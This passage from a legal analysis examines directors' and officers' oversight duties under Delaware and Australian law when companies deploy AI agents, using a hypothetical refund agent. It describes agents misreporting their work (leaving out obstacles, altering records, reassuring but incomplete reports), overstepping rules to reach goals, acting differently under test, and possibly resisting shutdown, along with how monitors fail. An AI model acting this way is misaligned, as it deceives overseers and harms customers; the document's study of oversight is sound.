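Monitoring software turns these signals into a long queue. Suppose the refund agent takes 40,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are improper, and a monitor catches 90% of the improper actions and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper actions | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Proper actions | about 400 | about 39,560 | 39,960 |
| All actions | about 436 | about 39,564 | 40,000 |

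Only one alert in 12 is genuine. Reading a day's alerts at three minutes each takes nearly 22 hours, or almost a full working day for three people.

If the agent acted improperly less often, each alert would be less likely to be genuine. If only 0.01% of its actions were improper, the monitor would still raise about 404 alerts a day, and only about one in 112 would be genuine. A more accurate monitor would help much more. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of proper actions instead of 1%, the original agent would set off about 76 alerts a day, nearly half of them genuine, and one person could read them all in under four hours.

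A chief who skips one of the day's 436 alerts is not consciously disregarding misconduct, because the odds are 11 to 1 that the alert is false. But a chief who knows the monitor's accuracy also knows that about 36 of each day's alerts are genuine violations. For liability, Laster requires a conscious failure to act that is sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith. Leaving the whole queue unread for three months could meet that standard if the chief knew that the violations were serious and unlawful. It probably would not if they were mostly minor breaches of the company's manual.

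The chief does not have to read every alert. A random sample of 50 would take two and a half hours to read and would contain about four genuine alerts on average, with about a 1% chance of containing none. Reading such a sample each day and correcting recurring problems would be a good-faith response, even though most of the genuine alerts would go unread. A chief who spent ten minutes a day on the queue would be closer to Kandi's audit committee, which spent half an hour on a year's transactions.

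Making the monitor less sensitive would also shorten the queue, and is reasonable if tests show that it removes mostly false alarms. If the chief does it only to stop the alerts, that is evidence that the chief chose not to know.

Even a genuine alert may not reveal why the agent acted. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, point out that it is often hard to tell which inputs determined an AI system's decision, and that this complicates both monitoring and investigating incidents. An overseer may need time to find the cause, but that doesn't justify letting the agent repeat the act in the meantime.

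### When the monitor is failing

A monitor can also miss violations without anyone noticing. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera argues that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, so a missed violation does not prove bad faith. But he also treats signs that the monitor is failing as warnings, which he calls "second-order red flags". His examples include declining accuracy, alert rates that stay the same for no clear reason, and a gap between the monitor's results and what regulators or whistleblowers report. In his post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise.

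In the invented figures, even a perfect agent would set off 400 false alarms a day. If the daily total fell from 436 to 120 while the agent did the same amount of work, the monitor or the kind of request must have changed, because better behaviour by the agent could not bring the total below 400.

A steady number of alerts can also be misleading. If improper actions doubled from 40 to 80 a day, alerts would rise by only 8%, to about 471, and a busy day could cause the same increase. The share of alerts that are genuine would nearly double, from 8% to 15%, but someone would have to read the alerts to find that out.

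Matera cites *Stone v. Ritter* as support, although the directors won that case. *Chou* supports him better. In that case, Glasscock accepted that a law firm's report to AmerisourceBergen about gaps in its compliance system could be a red flag, even though the report did not reveal the illegal syringes.

Matera thinks the legal standard stays the same, but he expects AI to change how people prove good faith. He expects judges to look for tests of the monitor, regular reviews of its performance and a clear route for reporting problems to superiors. He seems right that the standard stays the same, because it has never depended on what kind of system produced the warning. But a steady alert rate is a warning only to someone who knows what the rate should be, so a board that never learned this would be harder to sue than one that had studied the monitor carefully and then ignored a change.

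### The refund agent: doubled complaints and an ignored warning

In version 3 of the refund case, a report shows complaints doubling, and nobody asks why. If the chief received the report, a shareholder could show that there was a signal and that it reached the chief, but would struggle to show that the chief knew what it meant. Complaints can also double because a courier is losing parcels, and the total alone doesn't reveal the cause. The chief was careless not to ask, but carelessness is not enough for liability.

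The case against the chief would be stronger if the report quoted customers who had sent the same receipt three times, or if the chief had seen doubled complaints every month for a year. Laster accepts that someone who has notice of serious misconduct and doesn't investigate can be liable, so a chief who already suspects the agent can't avoid liability by deciding not to ask.

In version 4, a complaints manager warns the chief, who is the responsible officer, about the tactic in plain words, and the chief does nothing. The result depends largely on why. A chief who honestly misjudged the problem as trivial made a bad mistake but did not act in bad faith. If the chief replied that the agent should keep going until the end of the quarter because the savings were so good, that reply would give a shareholder strong evidence of bad faith. If the chief also knew that the tactic was illegal, the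 shareholder could allege a knowing violation of law, which Robert Rhee treats as a separate form of bad faith in an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

As in version 1, the shareholder would generally also have to show that the tactic broke consumer law. Harm would be easier to prove, since a fine or legal costs could count as harm.

The chief could have avoided all this with a fairly simple response. At McDonald's, a new policy, training and some presentations were enough to show that Fairhurst was not ignoring the problem. At AmerisourceBergen, on the facts alleged, legal reviews were not enough because nothing showed that anyone had changed how the syringe business worked. That same day, the refund chief could have had the software limit document requests to one per customer. Changing the habits of a large workforce takes months, but people can restrict or switch off an agent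 in minutes, so the chief would have little excuse for delay. The chief would then need to check that fewer customers were giving up, since the agent might have found another way to discourage them.

The directors in version 4 heard nothing about the tactic, so they had no warning. Laster accepted that directors may rely in good faith on an officer whose oversight is inadequate if they have no reason to know that it is.

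## When may someone rely on a report that an AI agent wrote?

Delaware law protects the directors of a company when they rely on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on advice from carefully chosen experts. It probably doesn't protect them when they rely on a report that comes only from an AI agent, because an agent is not an officer, an employee or a legal person. If a human officer checks the report and presents it to the board, the directors can probably rely on the officer.

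### What section 141(e) protects

Uebler points out in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that nobody can expect directors to have expertise in every matter that reaches them. Delaware's statute has therefore, since before 1950, "fully protected" a director who relies in good faith on certain material. Good faith means the director honestly believes the material is sound. A director who knows a report is false, or suspects it and decides not to ask, has no protection.

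The material must also come from a source that Section 141(e) covers. The section covers the company's records, as well as reports, opinions and other information "presented to the corporation" by its officers, its employees or a committee of the board. It also covers material presented by "any other person", such as a lawyer, accountant or investment bank.

To rely on these outsiders, a director must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence, and the company must have selected that person with reasonable care. If the retailer hired an accounting firm to audit its refunds, the directors could rely on the firm's figures, but they could not safely rely on its opinion about whether repeated demands for receipts break consumer law.

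The section protects only members of the board and its committees, so the operations chief can't use it. But if the chief honestly relied on a sensible source, that would still help answer a claim of carelessness or bad faith.

The Court of Chancery first recognised the section as a defence in 1994, in a case about the sale of Technicolor. It has since limited the defence to claims of carelessness against directors who had no personal interest in the decision. Uebler objects that the statute contains no such limit, and that honest directors with a personal interest end up guaranteeing their experts' work. This dispute matters little for oversight claims, which require bad faith, because a director who relies on a report in good faith does not act in bad faith by doing so.

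### Blind reliance at Trans Union and a missing total at Disney

The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) tried to use section 141(e) and failed. They ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, and in September 1980 they approved its sale for $55 a share after meeting for about two hours. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman, spoke for 20 minutes. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, but he had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. The directors saw no written valuation.

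The Delaware Supreme Court held that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a report must be relevant to the decision the board is making. The directors asked neither man how he had arrived at the price. If they had, they would have learned that nobody had valued the company.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court explained how a shareholder can defeat the defence that directors relied on an expert. Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, had left after 14 months with a severance package that shareholders valued at about $140 million. The board had relied on a pay consultant when it approved his contract, but neither the consultant nor the directors had calculated the cost of an early departure. The left column below paraphrases the court's list of examples, and the right column applies each one to a board that relies on an agent's report.

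| What the shareholder can show | How it might arise with an agent's report |
|---|---|
| The directors did not actually rely on the advice. | Nobody opened the report before the vote. |
| They did not rely on it in good faith. | A director knew that the agent had left out serious problems before. |
| They could not reasonably have believed that the subject was within the expert's competence. | The board treated a refund agent's output as an opinion on consumer law. |
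| The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were at fault. | The directors approved the agent for this work knowing that nobody had tested it. |
| The directors ignored important, available information so obvious that doing so was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. | Complaints about refunds filled the same board papers as the agent's report. |
| The decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud. | No report could protect the directors. |

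The Disney shareholders' complaint failed this test. The court let them amend it, but the directors won at trial. A report can therefore omit a very important number, and the directors who relied on it can still be protected. Trans Union's directors lost because they had almost nothing to rely on and asked no questions about the little they had.

### A record, an officer's statement, an expert's opinion or none of these?

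An agent's output probably does not become a company record just because the company stores it. If it did, a company could protect its directors' reliance on any outsider's opinion by saving a copy, and the conditions on competence and careful selection would be pointless. In Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), the heading of section 141 refers to "reliance upon books", which suggests ledgers more than opinions. On that reading, an automatic log of the refund agent's 40,000 daily decisions would probably count as a record, but the agent's weekly summary of the log is less clearly a record.

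The agent isn't an expert under the statute either, because the statute refers to a "person". The developer is a company and therefore a legal person, so a director might claim to have relied on the developer. But the developer supplied a tool and gave no opinion on this retailer's refunds. The claim would be stronger if the developer had reviewed the agent's work for the retailer and signed a report on it.

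Alfred Cowger argues in *Corporate Fiduciary Duty in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm's output falls outside the statute, and Martin Petrin's work on AI in management suggests the same. This seems right for a report that reaches the board directly from an agent. Directors who rely on such a report lose one defence, but a shareholder still has to prove gross negligence or bad faith to hold them liable.

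The other view is that directors are protected because they rely on the people who use and check the agent. Delaware's statute supports this view because its protection depends on who presented a report, not who wrote it. Officers have long presented reports that junior staff drafted and software calculated. If the operations chief reads the agent's summary, checks it and presents it to the audit committee, the committee is relying on an officer.

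*Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell 2026), by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reaches a similar result for Australia. Australia's statute presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if the director relied on it in good faith and assessed it independently. If the information is expert advice, the expert must be a person who gave or prepared it. Bell accepts that the expert may use AI, but thinks the director may then need grounds to believe that the expert uses it competently. He also doubts that a director can independently assess an AI system's advice when nobody can inspect the data or reasoning behind it.

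His doubt is weaker for a refund report than for strategic advice, because nobody needs to understand how a model works to count how many customers it asked for a second receipt. But the doubt does show that the person between the agent and the directors is there to judge the report. A chief who forwards the agent's summary unread has presented it only in a literal sense. The directors may still be protected if they don't know the chief didn't read it, but if they do know, they can hardly claim to be relying on the chief's judgment.

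### Tools that help people judge and tools that judge for them

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, offer a test for a related question, which is when courts should continue to defer to directors' decisions. They argue that courts have deferred on the assumption that directors' decisions, even the bad ones, are mainly their own. That assumption becomes doubtful when an opaque system effectively determines the result, so in their view deference is defensible only where algorithmic tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment".

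Bell's article contains a difficult case for Montagnani and Passador's test. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm, gave an algorithm called Vital a non-voting observer role on its board. But the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to approve investments without Vital's corroboration. The directors could still reject an investment that Vital favoured. Bell finds it hard to reconcile this apparent veto with a healthy board's collective decisions. Under that test, Vital supported the directors' judgment when they rejected an investment, but replaced it when they might have approved one.

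Few managers will announce such a rule, so one practical way to apply the test is to ask whether the reader could have used the report to disagree with the agent. For example, a chief who receives the number of refusals for each reason can decide that one of the reasons is unacceptable, while a chief who receives only a recommendation to continue has to accept or reject it blindly.

Montagnani and Passador also warn that oversight can turn into what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces judgment. Signing an agent's report could easily become such a ritual if managers do it as automatically as many Claude Code users seem to approve individual actions.

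### What the Star directors were entitled to believe

The Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* shows how courts treat directors when the people they trust withhold information. Star Entertainment, a casino operator, did business with junkets, which bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. The largest was Suncity. Senior staff knew about the conduct of Suncity's representatives in a gaming room called Salon 95 but did not tell the board. Customers were also using China UnionPay bank cards to fund gambling. When Star's bank asked Star to confirm that they were not, Star sent it a misleading email.

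The company regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued 11 directors and executives. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, sets out who breached the statutory duty of care and diligence:

| Defendant | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Breached the duty | A$700,000 and a six-year ban from managing companies |
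| Paula Martin, chief lawyer and later also head of risk | Breached the duty | A$400,000 and a seven-year ban |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Admitted a breach | A$180,000 and an 18-month ban |
| Harry Theodore, finance chief | Admitted a breach | A$60,000 and a nine-month ban |
| Seven non-executive directors | No breach | None |

Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) report the first two penalties in *ASIC v Bekier*. Hanrahan (2026) notes in *ASIC and The Star* that ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin.

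The non-executive directors won largely because they were entitled to trust management. Australian directors may rely on what officers report without verifying it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of facts that make reliance unsafe. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the non-executive directors could expect the chief executive and the chief lawyer to raise serious risks, and neither did. Some of the relevant information was in the board papers, but it was buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports.

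Lee stressed that clearing these directors did not mean he endorsed how they had governed Star. The evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds, and he attributed their success partly to how ASIC had framed its case.

In his earlier judgment on liability, from March 2026, Lee also commented on AI. These comments were not part of his ruling, because the case concerned casino dealings from years before and nobody's use of AI was in dispute. Directors had argued that they could not realistically absorb everything in their papers. Lee had some sympathy with the complaint and compared a modern set of board papers to "an electronic publishing project", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*. He still rejected the argument, because a board can control what it receives and insist on papers that people can digest.

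Lee accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and that open and principled use could ease the overload. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), he qualified this by saying that an AI summary doesn't replace careful reading, that boards should adopt formal policies instead of tolerating private use, and that papers should be digestible without AI. Hanrahan quotes his most general remark, that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

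Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reads Lee's remarks as meaning that a court cares whether directors can show their own judgment, not whether they used AI. Neely admits that the evidence is thin, but this reading fits what Lee wrote better than the conclusion of Maddocks, a law firm, that directors still have no clear pathway for using AI in their duties, which seems too pessimistic.

Lee's caution concerns summaries of existing papers, which a director can check by opening the papers. An agent's report on its own work is harder to check because the only fuller account may be a log with tens of thousands of entries. The caution therefore applies at least as strongly to such reports.

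### Managers who followed a chatbot

Two other decisions from 2026 involve people who acted on a chatbot's advice. The Australian case *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* concerned Lanmar, a Canberra engineering and consulting firm. According to Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, Lanmar had three equal shareholders, each controlled by a different person. Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor thought their fellow director, Drew Landes, was doing too little of the work, and they asked ChatGPT how to force him out.

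ChatGPT treated the dispute as an employment law matter and produced a plan for dealing with an underperforming employee, although Landes was a director who controlled a third of the shares. It also cited a nonexistent clause in the company's constitution. Justice Black found the two men's conduct oppressive, a legal term for treating a shareholder unfairly. Neely quotes his comment that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". The court ordered them to sell the company, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

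Section 141(e) did not apply in Australia, but the two men's reliance would have failed its conditions too. They used a general chatbot instead of a lawyer, and they could have found the mistake by reading their own constitution.

The Delaware case is more complicated because the chatbot's first answer was sensible. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) describes how Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the two founders and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025, Krafton's main forecast was that the studio's next game would trigger a further payment of $191.8 million.

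On 2 June, a Krafton executive named Park warned the company's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. ChatGPT then produced a strategy to follow if the two sides could not agree.

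Over the next month, Krafton followed most of it. The company locked the studio out of its publishing account on the games store Steam and posted a message to fans that was partly false. It also sent the founders a legal letter, and on 1 July it dismissed all three men. After a trial, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave Gill his job back and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment. She left any damages for later.

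*Krafton* is a contract case and doesn't interpret section 141(e), but its facts show why good faith is the statute's first requirement. A colleague and ChatGPT gave Kim the same unwelcome answer, and he then used ChatGPT to look for a way around it. A director who did this could not easily claim to have relied on advice. Kim also admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. Deleting such logs would make it harder for anyone in his position to prove what they had relied on.

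### How far agents' reports deserve trust

Drebber and Kim asked a chatbot for advice, but the refund chief has to decide whether to believe an agent's account of what it has already done. There is less evidence on this than on improper actions, and it is mixed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor but, in two tests, more often failed to mention an obstacle. Better conduct doesn't guarantee fuller reporting, so a deployer has to test for both.

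An accurate report can still mislead if the agent leaves out an obstacle it met. Suppose the refund agent could not open the complaints system one week and wrote its report from payment data alone. Every figure might be right, but a chief who saw no complaints in the report would assume there had been none.

Sometimes the agent changes the records as well, as one did with patients' laboratory values in the clinical trial task. Any report based on that database would have matched the altered values, so checking an agent's report against records the agent can edit provides very little evidence that the report is accurate.

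An honest report can also go out of date quickly. The agent that made the improper research grant payment had first reported the missing signature correctly. Someone who read only that report would have thought that the control had worked.

Agents sometimes disclose more when asked, as the agent at PocketOS did after the deletion. A chief may therefore learn more by asking "Which customers did you ask for documents twice?" than by reading a general summary. But the chief has to think of the question, and the answer is still only the agent's account.

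None of this measures how often an agent's routine report to a manager leaves out something important. Until a deployer measures that rate for its own agent and work, it has little basis for relying on the reports.

### Why a person has to answer for the report

An outside auditor would be a better source than the refund agent, because the agent decided which customers to ask for more documents and then wrote the only account of those decisions. The agent was also working to lower refund costs, and that goal did not require it to mention customers who gave up.

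However, section 141(e) doesn't require a report to come from an independent source. Directors routinely rely on officers who report on their own departments and have much stronger motives than software to hide bad news. This is tolerable because the officers are accountable for what they report. At Star, responsibility moved from the directors to the executives who had failed to inform them. The directors kept their protection, and the executives paid penalties and received bans.

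If a court protected directors who relied on an agent's report alone, responsibility would pass to something that can't pay a penalty or lose a career. This is a better reason to put a person between the agent and the board than any general claim that people are more honest. It also means that the person must have the time and access to check the report, because otherwise the company has only chosen someone to blame.

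### Checks that would restore reliance

The person who presents an agent's report needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the count of abandoned requests. Bell suggests that boards require management to disclose whether it used AI to prepare a report, how it obtained and verified the information, and whether it considers the result reliable. For the refund report, the chief could disclose all of this in a few lines.

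Verification is much easier if the report contains statements that a single case could disprove. For example, "The agent followed the refund policy" is too vague, but "No customer received more than one request for documents" is easy to test. Suppose the agent actually sent a second request in 5% of cases, or 2,000 a day. The chance that 60 randomly chosen cases would include none of these is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. At two minutes a case, one person could check all 60 in two hours.

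If the agent sent second requests in only 0.5% of cases, the person would need about 600 cases to be equally confident, so searching the whole log for second requests would make more sense. Sampling is better for questions that a search can't settle, such as whether the agent had a good reason to refuse a claim.

Staff can also test the report by submitting some test refund requests, checking the log for any that the agent handled improperly, and seeing whether its next report mentions them. The requests would have to look ordinary, since a model may behave differently when a request looks like a test.

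A second AI model can read far more of the log than a person can and may find things the first one left out. But its output has the same legal weakness as the agent's, and both models may miss the same things. Someone still has to test the second model and take responsibility for its results. Neely reports that another Australian decision, *Rogers v McDonald's Australia*, requires an AI tool to be traceable, testable, confidential and under human supervision. Traceability and testability are the most useful here because they let a person check the report without relying on the agent's own account.

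Refusing to use agents' reports at all would also be a mistake. An agent can read every refund request, which no manager could do. Some legal scholars think directors may eventually have a duty to use AI to inform themselves. Bell considers it too prescriptive to require boards to consult everything AI can find. He thinks a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide. An agent's report can be part of that information.

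### The refund agent that reports on itself

In version 2 of the refund case, the agent writes the only report and leaves out the tactic. Suppose the report reads: "Refund costs are down $40,000 a day. I asked for more evidence where claims looked doubtful." Both sentences are true, and the chief repeats them in a quarterly update to the audit committee.

The directors on that committee could probably rely on the update under section 141(e), because an officer whose job includes refunds presented it and they had no reason to doubt it. *Brehm* supports this, since Disney's directors did not lose their protection when their consultant left out the total cost. If the retailer's software had instead sent the agent's report straight to the directors, the statute probably would not cover it. They would still probably defeat an oversight claim, because believing a plausible report is not bad faith.

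The chief has no statutory protection, and has a weaker excuse because the chief let the agent choose the means and then accepted its account of them without checking. In Delaware this is probably carelessness, which is not enough for an oversight claim unless the chief knew the agent's reports left things out. The chief would be at greater legal risk in Australia, where carelessness can breach an officer's statutory duty.

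The chief is legally safer in version 2 than in version 1, which has no report on refusals, because the chief can now cite one. The customers are no better off, and the harm may well last longer, because a reassuring report gives the chief less reason to look for a problem.

The chief could have found the gap with simple arithmetic. Suppose the average refund is $20, and the agent saves $16,000 a day by detecting more false claims. The other $24,000 of the daily saving equals 1,200 refunds that the retailer no longer pays. The agent's report doesn't explain them, so before sending the update to the board, the chief should have asked which customers were no longer getting refunds.

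## Where do these doctrines break down for AI agents?

Oversight law works least well for AI agents where it relies on people below the board to fear punishment, object to orders or know that they are doing wrong. Companies can partly compensate by logging, testing and rerunning agents in ways they can't with employees. Whether or not AI is involved, shareholders hardly ever prove that directors acted in bad faith, so directors who oversee agents badly are unlikely to be held liable.

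### Why most claims end before trial

A shareholder has to allege facts that suggest bad faith in the complaint, before the court lets them question witnesses or search the company's emails. They can demand some board records beforehand, but usually little else.

A shareholder who has not asked the board to sue must also show that the board could not have considered the request fairly, usually because at least half of its members would probably be liable themselves. The judge assesses each director separately and ignores any carelessness that an exculpation clause covers. If too few directors are likely to be liable, the judge dismisses the case, even if the company clearly did wrong.

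Shareholders of Walgreens alleged that the pharmacy chain had dispensed and billed for too much insulin. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Court of Chancery had to decide whether six of the 12 directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. In its opinion, the court found that none did. The audit committee had heard regularly about a government investigation and a whistleblower's lawsuit. Within months of learning about the lawsuit, the company had changed its software so that pharmacies could dispense single insulin pens. The shareholders said this was too little, too late, but the court considered that complaint incompatible with bad faith.

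*Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counts 21 opinions on oversight claims after *Marchand*, the 2019 ruling on Blue Bell's ice cream. Judges refused to dismiss four of the first nine claims (44%) but only one of the next 12 (8%). The five surviving claims had passed only the first stage and could still fail. The count is several years old and leaves out claims settled without an opinion.

Courts still let some oversight claims proceed. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let a claim over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, which followed a company's bankruptcy, the court dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. But Sidley (2026) reports that the court let through a claim that the board had never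 set up adequate reporting, which is the alternative shareholders usually plead.

A second Boeing case is closer to the use of AI agents because it concerned targets. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board created a committee on aerospace safety, and management began presenting safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane in midair, causing minor injuries. Shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored warnings about manufacturing and set unsafe production targets. Zurn, who had let the earlier Boeing case continue, dismissed this one on 13 August 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (2026).

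Zurn found that the production plans rested on management's informed assessments of risk and feasibility. A board that gave an AI agent a demanding target could probably use the same defence if someone had checked that the agent could reach the target honestly. The refund chief never asked for that check. Zurn also required a red flag to be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that followed, so an alert that the refund agent had paid someone twice would probably not count as a warning that it was wearing other customers down.

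### The first trials

In 2018, shareholders sued the directors and officers of Meta, then called Facebook, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The shareholders claimed that the directors had consciously failed to oversee the company, which had made a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, in 2012. They also claimed that the directors had deliberately overpaid the FTC in a later $5 billion settlement so that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would avoid personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial on Privacy Scandal Features Tech, Politics A-List*. They wanted Zuckerberg and the other defendants to repay $8 billion personally, DLA Piper (2025) reports.

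The trial opened on 16 July 2025. The shareholders' expert, the law professor Neil Richards, described "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme. But under cross-examination he could not say whether the company had violated the 2012 agreement, according to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*. The two sides announced a settlement at the start of the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

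The settlement was for $190 million, about 2.4% of the claim. According to *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, the shareholders' lawyers, Meta also agreed to reform its whistleblower programme, its standards for director independence and its insider trading policies. The Court of Chancery later approved the deal. The sum was large for an oversight case, but the settlement did not clarify what counts as bad faith at trial. "No one likes to be a guinea pig for everyone else," the retired law professor Charles Elson said, explaining why the parties would settle, in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*.

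The claim against Blue Bell's directors was the first of its kind to go through a full trial, which ended in late March 2026. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony had given the court concerns about how the company monitored red flags. Delaware also has a commercial reason to keep such claims hard to win. Frank Favia, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, thought a ruling for shareholders could weaken Delaware in its competition with Nevada and Texas for companies.

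The Blue Bell trial took place 11 years after the listeria outbreak. If a retailer were sued over its refund agent, it might also need the agent's logs and instructions 11 years later, when the model had probably been out of use for years.

### A duty that directors fear more than they need to

Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began. He argues that its supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality" and that the doctrine's reputation has outgrown its basis. Companies have changed what their boards do, but courts rarely hold anyone liable. He repeated the criticism in a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, "How Caremark Has Become Oversized".

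*Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) reports that an oversight lawsuit follows virtually every corporate fiasco, and calls the doctrine one of the most important in corporate law. This is compatible with Shiman's finding, since shareholders can sue often and still lose often. Lawsuits and settlements give directors a reason to set up monitoring. When companies use AI agents, that reason may matter more than the small chance of a judgment, but it depends partly on directors overestimating their risk.

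Kershaw (2025), in *Where Is the Care in Caremark*, argues that an objective standard of care influences courts' decisions even though they formally reject it, and that they should admit this. If he is right, a board that left a dangerous agent unmonitored could be held liable without direct evidence of what the directors knew. His argument fits *Marchand*, where the court relied mainly on the lack of a monitoring system, better than the 2026 Boeing ruling, where the court insisted that directors must know they are failing in their duty.

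No case has tested these views on AI. According to Bongiorno and colleagues, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of 14 May 2026. In *Operational AI Washing*, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) still knew of no final decision on 9 June. Like Matera, they expect the courts to apply the existing principles unchanged.

Investors have made more progress suing over what companies say about AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of a proposed class action against CVS Health continue. The investors allege that CVS concealed how much of its profitability came from using AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. A company could therefore face a lawsuit over AI even if its directors were not at risk of liability for poor oversight.

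### Subordinates who cannot be punished

Without a ruling, the doctrines have to be judged by what directors can count on when they delegate to people. One thing they can count on is the threat of punishment, since a company can dismiss or sue a dishonest manager and a court can send one to prison.

Kolt argues that the usual ways to control someone who acts for you (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) all work less well on software. A bonus may not motivate an AI agent because, as Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it in an article he quotes, "robots don't necessarily care about money". Fines, prison and the threat of a ruined reputation fail for the same reason. Switching an agent off can be costly, and Kolt adds that some agents may be able to resist.

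Kolt thinks that building a desire for money or freedom into AI agents would backfire. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, because an AI agent is more likely to cause harm through incompetence than through disloyalty. Newer tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues support only part of this view. The agents weren't enriching themselves, but they had nearly always read the rules they broke, so ignorance doesn't explain the violations. They put the user's goal ahead of the rules, and it isn't obvious that either a bonus or a clearer manual would fix that.

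Kolt himself cites two replies. Lawrence Solum points out that corporations raise a similar problem, since nobody can imprison a corporation, and Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that developers may care a great deal about their reputations and could train agents accordingly. A company also has less need to deter an agent if it can take away the means of doing harm. It can revoke an agent's access to a database, for example, whereas it can't remove a dishonest clerk's ability to lie. Revoking access doesn't help with the refund agent's tactic, because the agent needs to be able to ask for documents.

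When AI agents replace a company's employees, the deterrents that applied to those employees disappear. The most convincing reply is that the duty of oversight never punished subordinates and still applies to directors and officers, who are people with money and careers to lose. But the threat to directors and officers is then the only deterrent left, and Delaware courts rarely carry it out.

### Nobody to object

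Directors can also count on some employees to refuse an improper order or report it. Michael Mullen, for example, took his concerns about the syringe business to AmerisourceBergen's chief executive and then sued. In experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, most people did not follow an explicit instruction to cheat, while the AI models mostly did.

Suppose the retailer had 200 refund clerks who all used the agent's tactic on a manager's orders, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it during the quarter. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Replacing the clerks with an agent removes all 200 chances. Customers can still complain, but each sees only one refund.

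This calculation makes human workforces look better than they are, because it assumes that employees decide independently. A culture of fear can silence all employees at once, and bad news never reached the board at Star or, apparently, at Blue Bell. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, also seem to behave better than the ones Köbis and colleagues tested.

A company can also arrange for reports that don't depend on an employee's courage. Its software can message the compliance officer whenever the agent asks a customer for documents twice, and no manager has to approve the message. But someone must have thought of that event beforehand, whereas a clerk can object to an unforeseen practice simply because it seems unfair.

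The retailer should therefore keep some people close enough to the work to notice such things. Whistleblower programme reforms like Meta's do little good if no person sees the misconduct.

### Nobody with guilty knowledge

In a company run by people, someone usually knows about the wrongdoing and often puts it in writing. In *Giuliano*, the court let red-flag claims against two officers continue because of internal communications. If an agent chooses the improper means, there may be no such communications, because no person knew about the wrongdoing.

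An agent may leave a log of its reasoning, perhaps including the rule it was about to break. Such a record would be powerful evidence of guilty knowledge if it were an employee's email, but perhaps nobody has read the agent's log. Glasscock would not assume that AmerisourceBergen's directors knew even about a search that the press had reported, so a court is unlikely to assume that directors knew about one entry in an agent's log.

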